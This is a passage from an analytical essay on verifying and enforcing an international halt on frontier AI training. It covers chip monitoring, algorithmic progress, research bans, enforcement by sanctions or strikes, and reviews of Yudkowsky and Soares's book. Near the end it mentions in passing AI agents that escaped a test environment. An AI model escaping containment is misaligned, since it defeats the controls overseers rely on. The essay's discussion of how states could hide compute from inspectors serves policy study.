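Another method is to ask the operator for a record of everything the chips did and then repeat randomly chosen parts of it on a computer that both sides trust. If a share $f$ of the record is false and the verifier repeats $k$ parts, the chance of hitting at least one false part is

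$$1 - (1-f)^k$$

If 1% of the record is false, 300 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one false part. This is encouraging because repeating 300 small pieces of work takes little computing. But it assumes that repeating the work always exposes a false part, and Baker and colleagues list tests for deliberately misleading records as an unsolved problem.

A record can also be accurate but leave out some of the work the chips did. To check for this, verifiers would use power meters and other sensors to estimate the chips' total work and compare it with the declared work. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, an error of 1% equals the work of 1,000 chips, enough for a banned run every 12 to 29 days. To detect one such run spread over a year, the error would have to be below 0.1%.

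Baker and colleagues don't claim that kind of accuracy. They set out to verify rules on the use of thousands of chips over several months, which is at least four times as much computation as the draft's ceiling, and they suggest that governments might start at hundreds of thousands of chips. Their work therefore supports verifying a halt with a considerably higher ceiling than Scher and colleagues propose. Governments might accept a higher ceiling at first, but it would leave less margin if the dangerous level turned out to be lower than they thought.

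All of these methods check whether someone is building a new model. Amodei's account of how AI sped up AI development in 2026 suggests that inspectors would now also need to check whether people were using existing models for forbidden research, which is much harder.

### What exists now and what needs years of work

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Each could in principle check compliance from start to finish on its own, so a cheater would have to get past all six.

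| Layer | What it would do | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of the work they do | Limited versions exist, probably not secure against a state |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | Needs development, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Meters measure activity, and trusted computers repeat samples of declared work | Needs development, but could fit existing chips |
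| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Verifiers question staff | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather their own evidence | Already in use |

The verification layers that rely on people are ready, but most of the technical ones are not. Security features in chips have a poor record. Intel reported that in 2024 people found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and its competitor AMD's versions of the relevant technology. Manufacturers usually cannot fix such flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

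Add-on devices may be ready sooner. One type is a tamper-resistant processor that sits beside the AI chip and checks its work. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test it in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They expect most of the other methods to need years of research.

Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne and two co-authors that security built into chips would take two to five years to develop, with less secure versions available in months. Scher and colleagues hope that fitting it to existing chips would take another one or two years, for a total of three to seven. They knew of no significant progress in the year after the estimate. If work had begun in earnest when they published their draft, chips that inspectors could trust remotely would be ready between late 2028 and late 2032.

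These delays partly reflect a lack of effort. Baker and colleagues found that little or no work was being done on most of the specific problems in early 2025. They report that one family of devices received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, and that funders expected to give between $2 million and $10 million for related hardware in 2025. A government that took a halt seriously could easily spend a hundred times as much, but skilled attackers would still need to test the devices before anyone relied on them.

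Scher and Thiergart also point out that governments can often make up for missing technology by granting more access, such as by admitting more inspectors where no trusted sensor exists. They conclude that many agreements could probably be verified even at short notice, given substantial political will. Monitoring a halt agreed in 2027 would therefore be technically possible at declared sites, but much more intrusive than monitoring one agreed in 2032.

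### What inspectors would see

The trade-off between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman describe also applies to AI data centres, which may hold a company's model weights and its customers' private data as well as military work.

One solution is a small computing centre that both sides guard. The verifier would supply the machines and protect them from interference, while the inspected country would control everything that left the building. The machines could examine a model or repeat part of a training run and send out little more than "pass" or "fail". Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a related idea with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, using security features in chips to run a confidential safety test. That pilot involved willing partners, but two rival states would each have to assume that the other's best hackers were trying to break in.

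Inspectors need less access to verify a plain ban than to verify many other agreements. They can limit the connections between chips without reading any code, much as the sensor outside the Soviet missile factory did not reveal how permitted missiles worked. The draft is far more intrusive where it allows new training, because anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP has to show the Technical Body all of the code and data. If secrecy became the main obstacle to a deal, negotiators could ban those runs as well, though this would prevent some useful research.

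### How large a hidden project could be

If intelligence agencies reliably find clusters of 10,000 H100s but miss those of 1,000, a hidden cluster of 1,000 could do between 1.2 × 10^25 and 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, at least twelve times the draft treaty's ceiling. Such a project would break the treaty, but it would not clearly produce anything new, because by MIRI's count GPT-4, released in 2023, had already passed 10^25 FLOP.

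A project with 10,000 chips could do ten times as much, and it would need only a tenth of the lowest estimate of the number smuggled into China. But it would use at least seven megawatts, and the drafters think agencies could probably find a site of that size. There may be a gap between the largest project a state could hide and the smallest that would be dangerous. Better algorithms would narrow that gap, and so would running several small sites as one.

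How soon a secret project was discovered would depend heavily on how many people knew about it. Baker and colleagues counted 85 core contributors to GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 712 to Google's Gemini. If each person in a secret project independently had a 1% chance per year of exposing it, a team of 85 would have a 57% chance of exposure within a year, and a team of 20 an 18% chance. In Gan's main example, cheating stopped being worthwhile once the chance of exposure within 12 months reached about 32%. With the invented 1% figure, a team of about 39 would reach that level.

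A state would choose its staff carefully, so 1% may be too high. But the calculation leaves out builders, electricians and suppliers, as well as satellites and intercepted messages. The number of people needed will probably fall as AI does more of the engineering. A halt that began after that would have to rely more on the technical layers, which need years of work.

In November 2025 Scher and colleagues thought large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet, but that governments might build some as they realised what was at stake. They want intelligence agencies to start counting chips and locating clusters before any agreement, because a facility that a state built and hid before inspections began would be much harder to find than one it had to build under observation.

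## Whether research, better algorithms and dispersed training would defeat a halt

Counting chips holds back AI only while dangerous AI takes many chips to build. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation, which is usually called algorithmic progress, though some of it comes from better training data.

### How fast the same result gets cheaper

Scher and colleagues took their figure, a threefold fall each year in the compute needed for a given ability, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). Ho's team studied more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a set score halved about every eight months. Their 95% range of 5 to 14 months means a yearly fall by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3. The estimate covers only pretraining, not later stages such as training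 a model to reason before it answers, which have become much more important since.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. They assumed that a model's position $C$ depends on its training compute $F$ as

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

where $k$ is how much extra compute helps and $b$ is the quality of the developer's methods. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, the compute needed for the same ability falls by a factor of

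$$e^{\Delta b / k} = e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

The answer is very sensitive to $k$, which could be estimated from only three families of models. Separate estimates for each family gave factors of about 4, 5 and 20, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), but they measure something slightly different, namely how quickly the minimum compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls once someone has reached it. For models released between 2023 and 2025, that minimum fell by a median factor of 16 a year across levels, and by a weighted average of about 60. Factors for individual levels ranged from 2 to 30,000, which a reader of the full post took as a sign that the method was unreliable. Even so, the post's forecast was a factor of about 20 over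 the following year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200, fairly close to the factor of about 13 implied by the reader's own forecast.

Catching up is faster partly because latecomers can train on a stronger model's answers. That would help a developer violating the halt to match the best existing systems, but it would help much less in going beyond them. The figures of 16 and 60 are therefore a poor guide to how fast anyone could approach superintelligence during a halt.

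Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares these and other estimates. Its author guesses a factor of about 10 a year, probably between 2 and 50, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

### What this does to a cap

The largest published estimate for a training run is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 500 times the draft's ceiling of 10^24. If efficiency improves by a factor of $g$ each year, a run at the ceiling would match it after

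$$T = \frac{\ln 500}{\ln g}$$

years. The last column of the table applies the same arithmetic to the sixteen H100s that the draft leaves unmonitored.

| Yearly gain | Source | Until a run at the ceiling matches the largest run | Until one chip does the work of sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 5.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 6 times | Ho, Denain and colleagues | 3.5 years | 1.5 years |
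| 16 times | MIRI, median | 2.2 years | 1 year |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 1.5 years | 8 months |

Scher and colleagues accept that home computers would eventually become dangerous, but they doubt that governments could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try. Any growth in the number of chips would also help cheats, as in Gan's model.

Matching the largest existing model is not the same as building a superintelligence. The table also assumes that research continues as before, with as many people and ever larger experiments, but a halt would change both.

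In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace past algorithmic gains to particular inventions. Measured on a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gains they could reconstruct came from two changes: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and its training data. Both save more computing power the larger the training run is. If future inventions are like that, a cap on the size of training runs would also slow algorithmic progress. But the team tested only very small models, and Epoch AI points out that they extrapolated across five orders of magnitude.

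In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations in two leading models and estimated that developers could have produced half of them with no more than eight H100s. He therefore doubts that a limit on compute alone would slow progress dramatically. His result conflicts less with that of Gundlach's team than it appears to, because he counted innovations while they measured how much each one saved. The half that needed little compute may have supplied only a small part of the gain.

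### Why the draft restricts research too

Article VIII of the draft agreement restricts research mainly for this reason. Scher and colleagues add that progress can come in jumps. The transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate, and inspectors might have little warning of another such jump. A wholly different approach to AI might need very little compute.

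Members could not fund, teach or publish research that the Technical Body had banned. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) guesses that once such work became a crime, total effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level. It is harder to say how much progress would slow. If a tenth of the effort produced a tenth of the progress, the 5.7 years in the table would become 57. If the remaining researchers concentrated on the best ideas and the rate of progress only halved, it would become about 11. Either would allow several years of safety research, but an eighty-year halt would require the Technical Body to keep lowering the ceiling.

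### How governments would check on researchers

Scher lists 28 possible methods. He relies mainly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to uncover secret projects, and governments could pay the whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

Known AI companies would have to accept much closer supervision. Auditors could work inside them full-time, and software could scan their code and report only whether it contained forbidden methods. Inspectors would also check approved training runs for unfamiliar techniques. A secret laboratory that tried to run a better algorithm on a large declared cluster would then risk exposure, but this check would not catch a laboratory that had a large hidden cluster.

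Few people can develop frontier AI. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading companies at about 5,000, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Governments could interview many of them and keep track of where they work. They could also offer them other work, as an international centre set up in 1994 did for former Soviet nuclear scientists.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. A team that wants to be sure of an improvement therefore has to use more chips, which makes the team easier to find. Early experiments are harder to detect. Eight H100s are half the number the draft lets anyone keep unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world.

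AI systems that can do research would weaken both advantages. A secret project would no longer have to recruit scarce experts whose absence someone might notice, and it could run as many AI researchers as its chips allowed. Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, says a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a few. The project would still need compute for experiments, but researchers disagree about how much this need would limit automated research.

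Scher argues that close monitoring of AI systems at least raises fewer moral and legal objections than close monitoring of people. Operators of declared chips could run only approved models, or software could screen users' requests to those models. Neither method is reliable yet, because nobody can prove that a model is incapable of research and users can disguise their requests. If Amodei is right that AI has already made AI development drastically faster, a halt agreed in 2027 could depend much less on the scarcity of experts than the drafters assumed in 2025.

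### Scientific freedom and the line between kinds of work

A ban on publishing or teaching mathematics would face a serious challenge in American courts. The closest precedent is a 1946 law that makes information about how to build nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even someone who has never worked for the government. Whether the law is constitutional remains unsettled. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. AI research involves far more people than bomb design did and has many more peaceful uses, so judges might be less willing to defer to the government.

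Scientists have sometimes accepted limits voluntarily, as in 1975, when biologists at a conference at Asilomar agreed not to carry out certain dangerous experiments with DNA. Those limits were narrow and left most of the field free to continue, whereas a halt would end the main work of several large companies. It would also give governments a reason to watch scientists and read their files, and Scher names political repression and suppression of legitimate research as major risks.

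It would often be hard to tell which research the agreement forbade. Suppose a hospital team, whose work the draft permits, finds a way to train its image-reading system on a tenth of the data, and the method also works for general-purpose language models. The draft includes a provision for accidental discoveries like this, under which governments are to provide a secure way to report them, but a scientist who expects to lose the right to publish has a reason not to report one.

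Improvements in training data may be even harder to define. Scher deliberately leaves open which research an agreement should ban. This makes his subject more manageable but leaves out much of the difficulty. A ban on a few kinds of experiment might be fairly easy to check but do little, while a broad ban could cover a good deal of ordinary computer science. He says he remains uncertain how easily countries could verify compliance. They could probably make large, organised research programmes rare, but they could hardly prove that no small group was doing banned research somewhere.

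### Training spread over many sites

Newer training methods reduce the data that chips have to exchange, which makes it easier to spread a training run over several sites. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish a single developer using several clusters from volunteers pooling their machines. The single developer is the greater worry for an international halt, because a government could own all the sites and keep the project secret.

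Scher and Thiergart warn that even modest advances could force inspectors to monitor many small clusters that would be harmless on their own. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) concludes that the draft treaty's rule on registering sites would not by itself prevent distributed training, and calls for a tighter rule. Rahman works at MIRI, as the drafters do, so this criticism comes from someone who wants the treaty to succeed.

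*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the assumption that frontier training happens in large, identifiable data centres "increasingly fragile" and suggests that it could fail within a decade. It also cites Mueller, a critic who thinks governments could control AI compute only by controlling distributed computing as a whole, which he considers unrealistic at best.

Mueller's argument is stronger against a permanent system of control than against a halt of a few years. Spreading chips over many buildings makes each building harder to notice, but the developer still has to get the chips, and using more sites usually means more people know about them. Kryś and colleagues likewise think export controls would remain useful. But the draft's restrictions on research cannot withdraw methods researchers have already published.

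### Models that anyone can already download

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone can run it or train it further. Some people argue that it is too late for a halt because copies of these models are now all over the world.

They are right about the copies. Barnett thinks a government could probably never prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy of a model, even an unreleased one.

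Whether this makes a halt pointless depends on what the existing models can do. In August 2026, Barnett still judged that existing systems were not catastrophically dangerous. He defines that term broadly, to include any model that could substantially help to build a dangerous successor or that someone could modify to do so. An open-weight model could therefore make a halt much harder to maintain even if the model were not a threat in itself.

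Scher suggests that open-source developers' knowledge is perhaps several months behind the frontier. If their models trail by a similar amount, and the frontier companies' models were already speeding up AI research by the summer of 2026, open models with comparable skills could appear in 2027.

A halt could prevent companies from training and publishing more capable models, but it could not undo the spread of existing weights and published methods, and it would do little to stop criminals from using the models they already have. The draft's limit on further training would also cover existing open models, at least on chips that inspectors know about. These restrictions would address most of what matters to someone whose main fear is superintelligence, as long as existing models cannot do the remaining research themselves.

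Barnett also sorts the obstacles to a future halt by how easily governments could reverse them. He considers a state's refusal to accept inspections reversible, but algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. If he is right and governments wait for the politics to improve, a halt may by then require controls on ordinary computers.

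## How a halt could be enforced against cheats and holdouts

When inspectors or spies find a forbidden project, someone still has to stop it. How hard that would be depends mainly on whether the project belongs to a small country that never joined the halt, a member that is secretly cheating, or the United States or China.

### What the draft and the book propose

The draft agreement uses similar measures against all three. Members would refuse to sell chips to outsiders, and could respond to a forbidden project with trade sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, or in an emergency, Article XII would let them sabotage the project by cyber attack, seize its chips or bomb its hardware. The attacker would have to state publicly what its targets were and under what conditions it would stop, and could not annex territory or try to change the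 regime.

Any member could take these steps without asking the Executive Council, which would review them only afterwards. Because the Council needs unanimity, it could not condemn an attack by the United States or China unless the attacker agreed. A smaller country might reasonably worry that one of them would use AI as a pretext for an attack.

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that if a country presses ahead despite international pressure, "the use of military force by signatory nations may be required". They call this "not ideal" and want governments to make the threat so clear that nobody has to carry it out. But they think "saving the human race ought to qualify" as a reason for a limited attack, and even for a war if the other country fought back.

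Yudkowsky has had to clarify that he means lawful action by governments. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he accepts that a treaty rests on force, but describes that force as "meant to be predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided", unlike violence by individuals. Replies to the essay quote him withdrawing an earlier spoken remark that imagined the United States and China promising to use nuclear weapons to enforce a treaty. He says conventional weapons would be enough.

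It is less clear whether such force would be lawful. A reader of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky's 2023 article for TIME, knew of no treaty that allows force against a country that has neither signed it nor attacked anyone. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article concerns armed attacks, and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Authorisation by the Security Council would largely settle the legal question. Any of the Council's five permanent members could veto it, however, so this route might work against a small holdout but not against one of those five.

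### Withholding chips from a country that stays out

Sanctions did not stop North Korea from building a bomb, as the supplement's annotated treaty concedes, but North Korea could mine its own uranium and build its own reactor. A small country could not make its own advanced AI chips, because it would depend on the few foreign companies that supply the designs, factories, machines and memory. An article in the online magazine Persuasion argues that this narrow supply chain would make a ban enforceable. That seems right for small holdouts, since withholding chips works even if their governments never change their minds.

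MIRI's proposal would also ban imports of AI services from holdouts, stop holdouts from renting members' chips remotely, and make it illegal for members' citizens to help them with banned research. Poorer countries that joined would get technical help and would not have to pay the full cost of monitoring. Meanwhile, the holdouts' existing chips would wear out.

MIRI worries most about researchers moving to a holdout and about better algorithms being developed there. Frontier researchers are so few that even a handful moving could matter a great deal, and better algorithms would reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needed. MIRI expects a country with little compute to need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage this way, but that estimate seems less reliable if AI systems can do much of the research.

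Withholding chips could also restrain a country too dangerous to bomb, such as Russia, which has thousands of nuclear warheads but makes hardly any advanced chips. It would work much less well against China, which is building its own chip industry, and the United States would have little to fear from an embargo on chips that its own companies design.

### Dealing with a member that cheats

Under Article XI, an accused member has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council then orders an inspection, the member must open the site within 24 hours, while foreign officials watch it and may search anyone who leaves. The Council can respond to a violation by demanding more monitoring or the surrender of chips. That would probably be enough if a ministry or company had gone slightly over a limit.

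This timetable is too slow to stop a run at the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, which 100,000 H100s could finish in three to seven hours. But the largest known training run was about 500 times bigger. On the same chips, a run that size would take

$$500 \times (3 \text{ to } 7 \text{ hours}) \approx 2 \text{ to } 5 \text{ months}$$

A hidden site would probably have fewer chips and need longer to train a model. If intelligence agencies noticed such a project in its first few weeks, governments would have time to ask questions, inspect the site and impose sanctions before anyone considered bombing it. Better algorithms would shorten that time. If the cheat had already finished training and copied the model elsewhere, destroying the data centre would come too late.

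### What strikes on nuclear sites achieved

Governments have bombed other countries' nuclear sites several times, usually where the target was much weaker than the attacker.

| Attack | What it destroyed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Israel on Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | A nearly finished reactor that France had supplied | Iraq never rebuilt it, but expanded a secret programme to enrich uranium |
| Israel on al-Kibar, Syria, 2007 | A nearly finished reactor that North Korea had helped to build, according to US officials | Syria cleared the site, did not retaliate, and is not known to have rebuilt it |
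| Israel and the United States on Iran, June 2025 | Much of Iran's equipment for enriching uranium | Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and kept inspectors away from the bombed sites |

Defenders of the Osirak strike argue that Iraq might otherwise have had a bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Critics reply that the reactor was a poor way to make one, because French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching. The strike destroyed the reactor but may well have made Iraq more determined to build a bomb. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein put several thousand people to work on an unmonitored programme, which ended only because he lost the Gulf War.

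Israel's strike on Syria is the clearest success. Syria had one known reactor and depended on foreign help. Israel also didn't officially acknowledge the strike for more than ten years, which let the Syrian government pretend that nothing important had happened and made it easier not to retaliate. The draft agreement would make this harder because it requires the attacker to issue a public statement.

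Iran shows how a country with its own industry can recover from attacks. Around 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet wrecked about a thousand of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. The United States and Israel reportedly built the worm. Iran soon replaced the centrifuges. The strikes of June 2025 did far more damage, but American estimates of how long they set back Iran's nuclear program ranged from a few months to about two years. The fighting killed around a thousand people in Iran and about thirty in Israel. Inspectors lost track of roughly 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

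Scher and colleagues also cite Operation Desert Fox, the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, as a precedent, but it is a discouraging one. Inspectors left just before the bombing and Iraq did not let them back for almost four years, although Saddam Hussein had already suspended his weapons programmes. A halt would depend heavily on inspectors, so losing them could do more harm than bombing would prevent.

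A large data centre is easier to strike than a uranium plant under a mountain, and a country that could no longer buy chips would struggle to replace those it lost. In that respect, a small holdout would be more like Syria than Iran. But someone could save the model's weights on a few hard drives, and the country would probably build its next project underground or spread it over several sites. Strikes might delay a weaker country by months or years, especially alongside an embargo, but they could hardly sustain a halt for decades alone.

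### If the United States or China broke out

Critics argue that no government would bomb a data centre in China or the United States, because the response might be nuclear, and that a threat nobody believes deters nobody. Suppose a leader thinks a rival's project has a probability $r$ of causing human extinction, that a strike has a probability $s$ of stopping it, and that the strike has a probability $q$ of starting a nuclear war. If extinction is a loss of $D$ and nuclear war a loss of $N$, striking makes sense only when

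$$r s D > q N$$

With invented figures of 50% for $s$ and 20% for $q$, a leader who considers extinction ten times as bad as nuclear war would strike if $r$ was above 4%. A leader who considers them equally bad, because either would destroy the country, would strike only if $r$ was above 40%. The threat is therefore credible from someone as worried as Yudkowsky and Soares, but doubtful from many of the leaders who might have to make it.

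Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the threatened government would share the fear of AI and keep to the treaty, so nobody would have to bomb it. This is a good reason to expect compliance while the fear lasts. But a superpower that broke the treaty would probably have lost that fear, perhaps because a new president dismissed the danger or because its scientists thought they had found a way to control the system. The other side could then no longer rely on shared fear to keep that superpower in compliance.

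Early detection helps more, because a government that discovered the project months before it was dangerous could protest, impose sanctions, sabotage the computers, or restart its own programme within the response window that Gan describes. MIRI accepts that members who doubted they could stop a project might abandon the agreement and race instead. That would end the halt, though with less immediate danger than an attack on a nuclear power.

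Governments could also slow a breakout. Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Their proposal leaves the chips in place so people can keep using today's AI, but then either superpower could restart quickly. The supplement mentions two other possibilities: chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences, and data centres located in third countries, which could seize them. Either would probably restrain a superpower better than a threat to bomb it. But each government would have to give its rival some control over computers its own economy relied on, and the hardware locks would first have to be secure.

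### Whether any treaty is strong enough

In *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, a reviewer with a background in social science and national security makes a broader objection. The reviewer says that arguing AI will kill everyone and then asking for a treaty is like warning of a drug war on your street and then asking the homeowners' association to condemn violence. The reviewer compares the proposal to the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, which outlawed war but failed to prevent it, and says the Baruch Plan failed in much better conditions than today's.

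When a reader asked for something stronger, the reviewer suggested either a world government that would ban AI or confining everyone who knew how to build it and hunting down those who refused. Governments would have to accept even a nuclear war with China if necessary. The reviewer doubts either plan would succeed and suspects that any workable shutdown would have to make AI unprofitable.

A reviewer compared the draft agreement to a homeowners' association. The comparison is unfair when the violator is a small country, because a homeowners' association has no police, whereas the agreement's members would include the countries with the strongest armies and, if Taiwan and the Netherlands cooperated, would control the supply of chips. One reader replied that getting a few great powers to agree to bomb any data centre they could not monitor would take far less effort than creating a world government.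 But that assumes the great powers agree. If one of them broke the agreement, the reviewer's comparison would be much closer, because nobody has authority over the United States or China.

A world government would remove that difficulty but not the others. Its police would still have to find hidden chips and secret research, and whoever ran it might decide to build superintelligence themselves.

If the reviewer is right, the danger is just as great, but fewer people can hope that a treaty will save them. The reviewer suspects that a politically realistic version of the book would have to be called "Everyone's Going to Die". Someone less certain of catastrophe could put more effort into safety research, or support a halt that was likely to last only a few years. The objection is much stronger against a long halt than a short one. If a superpower left after six years, a plan that needed eighty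 would have failed, but Carlsmith, who thinks a few years of AI-assisted research might be plenty, could still consider those six years well worth having.

### Who ends a halt, and what keeps it going

The draft sets no end date for the halt. As long as the United States and China were the only members of the Executive Council, both would have to agree before frontier development could resume. Other members would attend a review conference every three years but have no vote on the outcome. Either superpower could keep the halt in place even if most scientists thought it was safe to resume development, and the one that expected to lose a renewed race would have good reason to do so.

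A deadlock would gradually weaken the halt, because both countries would also have to agree to any lasting reduction in the training limits. Without reductions, better algorithms would make those limits too loose. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of scrapping the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

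Only Congress could lift a proposed American moratorium on building data centres, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #71*. To do so, it would have to pass laws that meet conditions such as federal review of AI products before release. This requirement makes it harder for a president to end the ban quietly, but a later Congress could still repeal the moratorium outright.

Treaties are easier for a president to leave. The INF Treaty was also of unlimited duration, but the United States left it in 2019. American presidents have usually been able to withdraw without a vote in Congress, and the draft's twelve months' notice fits easily within a four-year term. If each new presidential term carried a 10% chance of withdrawal, the treaty would have an 81% chance of surviving two terms but only a 12% chance of surviving the twenty terms in eighty years:

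$$0.9^{2} = 0.81, \qquad 0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

The risk per term would have to be about 3.4% for the halt to have an even chance of lasting eighty years. These figures leave out changes of leader in China.

The draft treaty requires each member to ban the research at home and punish violations, and these national laws could make the halt more durable. An American president who left the treaty would still need Congress to repeal those laws. The president could decline to enforce them, but companies might hesitate to spend billions on training runs for which the next administration could prosecute them.

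## Charges of wishful thinking on both sides

Advocates of a halt and people who prescribe research each accuse the other side of staking everyone's survival on something that probably won't happen. Some of these accusations are about politics, but others are about how dangerous AI is, which evidence about governments could not settle.

### What reviewers said about the book's politics

The blogger Scott Alexander, who worked on the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario *AI 2027*, mostly liked *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But in his *Book Review* (2025) he compares its pages on monitoring chips to "socialists debating what jobs they'll each have in the commune after the Revolution". He wants to know how anyone would get the major countries to agree to an arms control regime, since he never doubted that they could run a decent one once they agreed. He finds little about this in the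 book beyond asking politicians to signal that they are open to a treaty and asking everyone else to spread the word, protest and vote.

Alexander calls this a stretch but doesn't rule it out, since most Americans with an opinion on AI dislike the technology. He also remembers gently telling Yudkowsky that writing Harry Potter fan fiction was a poor use of his time. The story later drew many talented students into AI safety. That is a reason to hesitate before dismissing long shots, although people tend to remember the ones that worked.

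Soares concedes much of Alexander's point. In the 2025 Carnegie Endowment podcast *Will AI Kill Us All?*, he told the host, Jon Bateman, that there was little appetite for a halt, "mostly because people haven't noticed the issue". The accidents of 2026 got officials' attention and no halt followed, but Soares could fairly answer that the accidents alerted officials to hacking rather than to superintelligence.

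Other reviewers were harsher. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* (2025) introduces the book as a blend of "third-rate sci-fi, low-grade tech analysis and bad geopolitical assessment". *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* reports that the reviewer who compared a treaty to a homeowners' association resolution also found "rosy optimism about international cooperation" in the book. "Optimism" seems the wrong word, because a person can say that a treaty is necessary without expecting one. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that the world can't just decide not to build such AI, since the chips are everywhere, and that restraint by the big developers would only delay the outcome.

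The Washington Free Beacon's objection that "unilateral disarmament does not work" is reasonable when applied to a moratorium on American data centres, but it doesn't apply to an agreement that stops China at the same time.

### Objections that depend on the size of the danger

In her 2025 Asterisk review, *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier reports that mainstream safety organisations object to the book's demands on grounds of both feasibility and cost, seeing them as "policies that can't be implemented and would tank the global economy if they were".

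Collier, by contrast, calls the monitoring of chips "draconian" and argues that the case for it depends on some very specific beliefs about AI, above all that one system will leap so far ahead, so fast, that nobody gets a second try. She expects AI to improve more gradually, which would let researchers catch misbehaving systems early and learn from them. Yudkowsky has replied that his argument doesn't depend on a sudden leap. Their disagreement is about how AI will develop, so someone could agree with Collier and still think a treaty would be easy to sign.

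Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar objection in 2023. He said that asking people to discuss AI safety was like asking people in 1930 about the safety of the turbojet engine, which nobody had yet invented, according to Fortune's *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers preposterous* (2023). Engineers could hardly have written useful rules for jets in 1930, but they later learned from engines that failed, and no failure killed more people than were aboard the plane or underneath it. Halt advocates don't think the world would survive its first failure with superintelligence. The comparison is also weaker now because researchers can study AI agents that escaped a test environment, which is something like having an early engine to take apart.

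### The charge against research prescribers

Halt advocates reply that those who prescribe research are the ones thinking wishfully. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Miotti argues that AI capabilities are growing far faster than understanding of how to control them, and cites a remark by Amodei that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models. He adds that even if a brilliant scientist found a solution, "there is no one to stop a different company, or country, from rushing ahead" without it.

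People at MIRI are ruder when they accuse others of wishful thinking. Alexander sums up their view of gradual measures as "like trying to protect against an asteroid impact by wearing a hard hat". Yudkowsky and Soares write that researchers who are hopeful about alignment sound like alchemists announcing how to turn lead into gold. Collier objects to the comparison, pointing out that real alchemical texts are very specific and read more like lab notes.

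Soares makes a better argument from the researchers' own numbers. He says some of them give humanity a 70 or 75% chance of getting through and think a stop is impossible. He argues that a city would close a bridge with a 25% chance of collapsing and build a better one. The example shows why anyone who believes those odds should want a halt, but not that they could get one, since a city can close its own bridge without asking a rival city to close another.

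Those who prescribe research have a fair answer to the charge that their methods are untested. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the path to superintelligence "gives a bunch of opportunities for mitigating risk" and that most effort should go into using them. If that is right, researchers can test their methods on each generation of AI before anyone builds the next. But they would still run the most important test last, on a system that could overpower humans if the methods failed.

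They have a weaker answer to Miotti's second point. A method protects people only if every developer close to the frontier uses it, and some may be careless or short of time. A careful company far ahead of the rest might set the standard, but no company had such a lead in 2026. Good methods spread more easily if they are cheap and don't make products worse, and nobody knows yet whether the necessary ones will meet both conditions.

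### Whether pessimism fulfils itself

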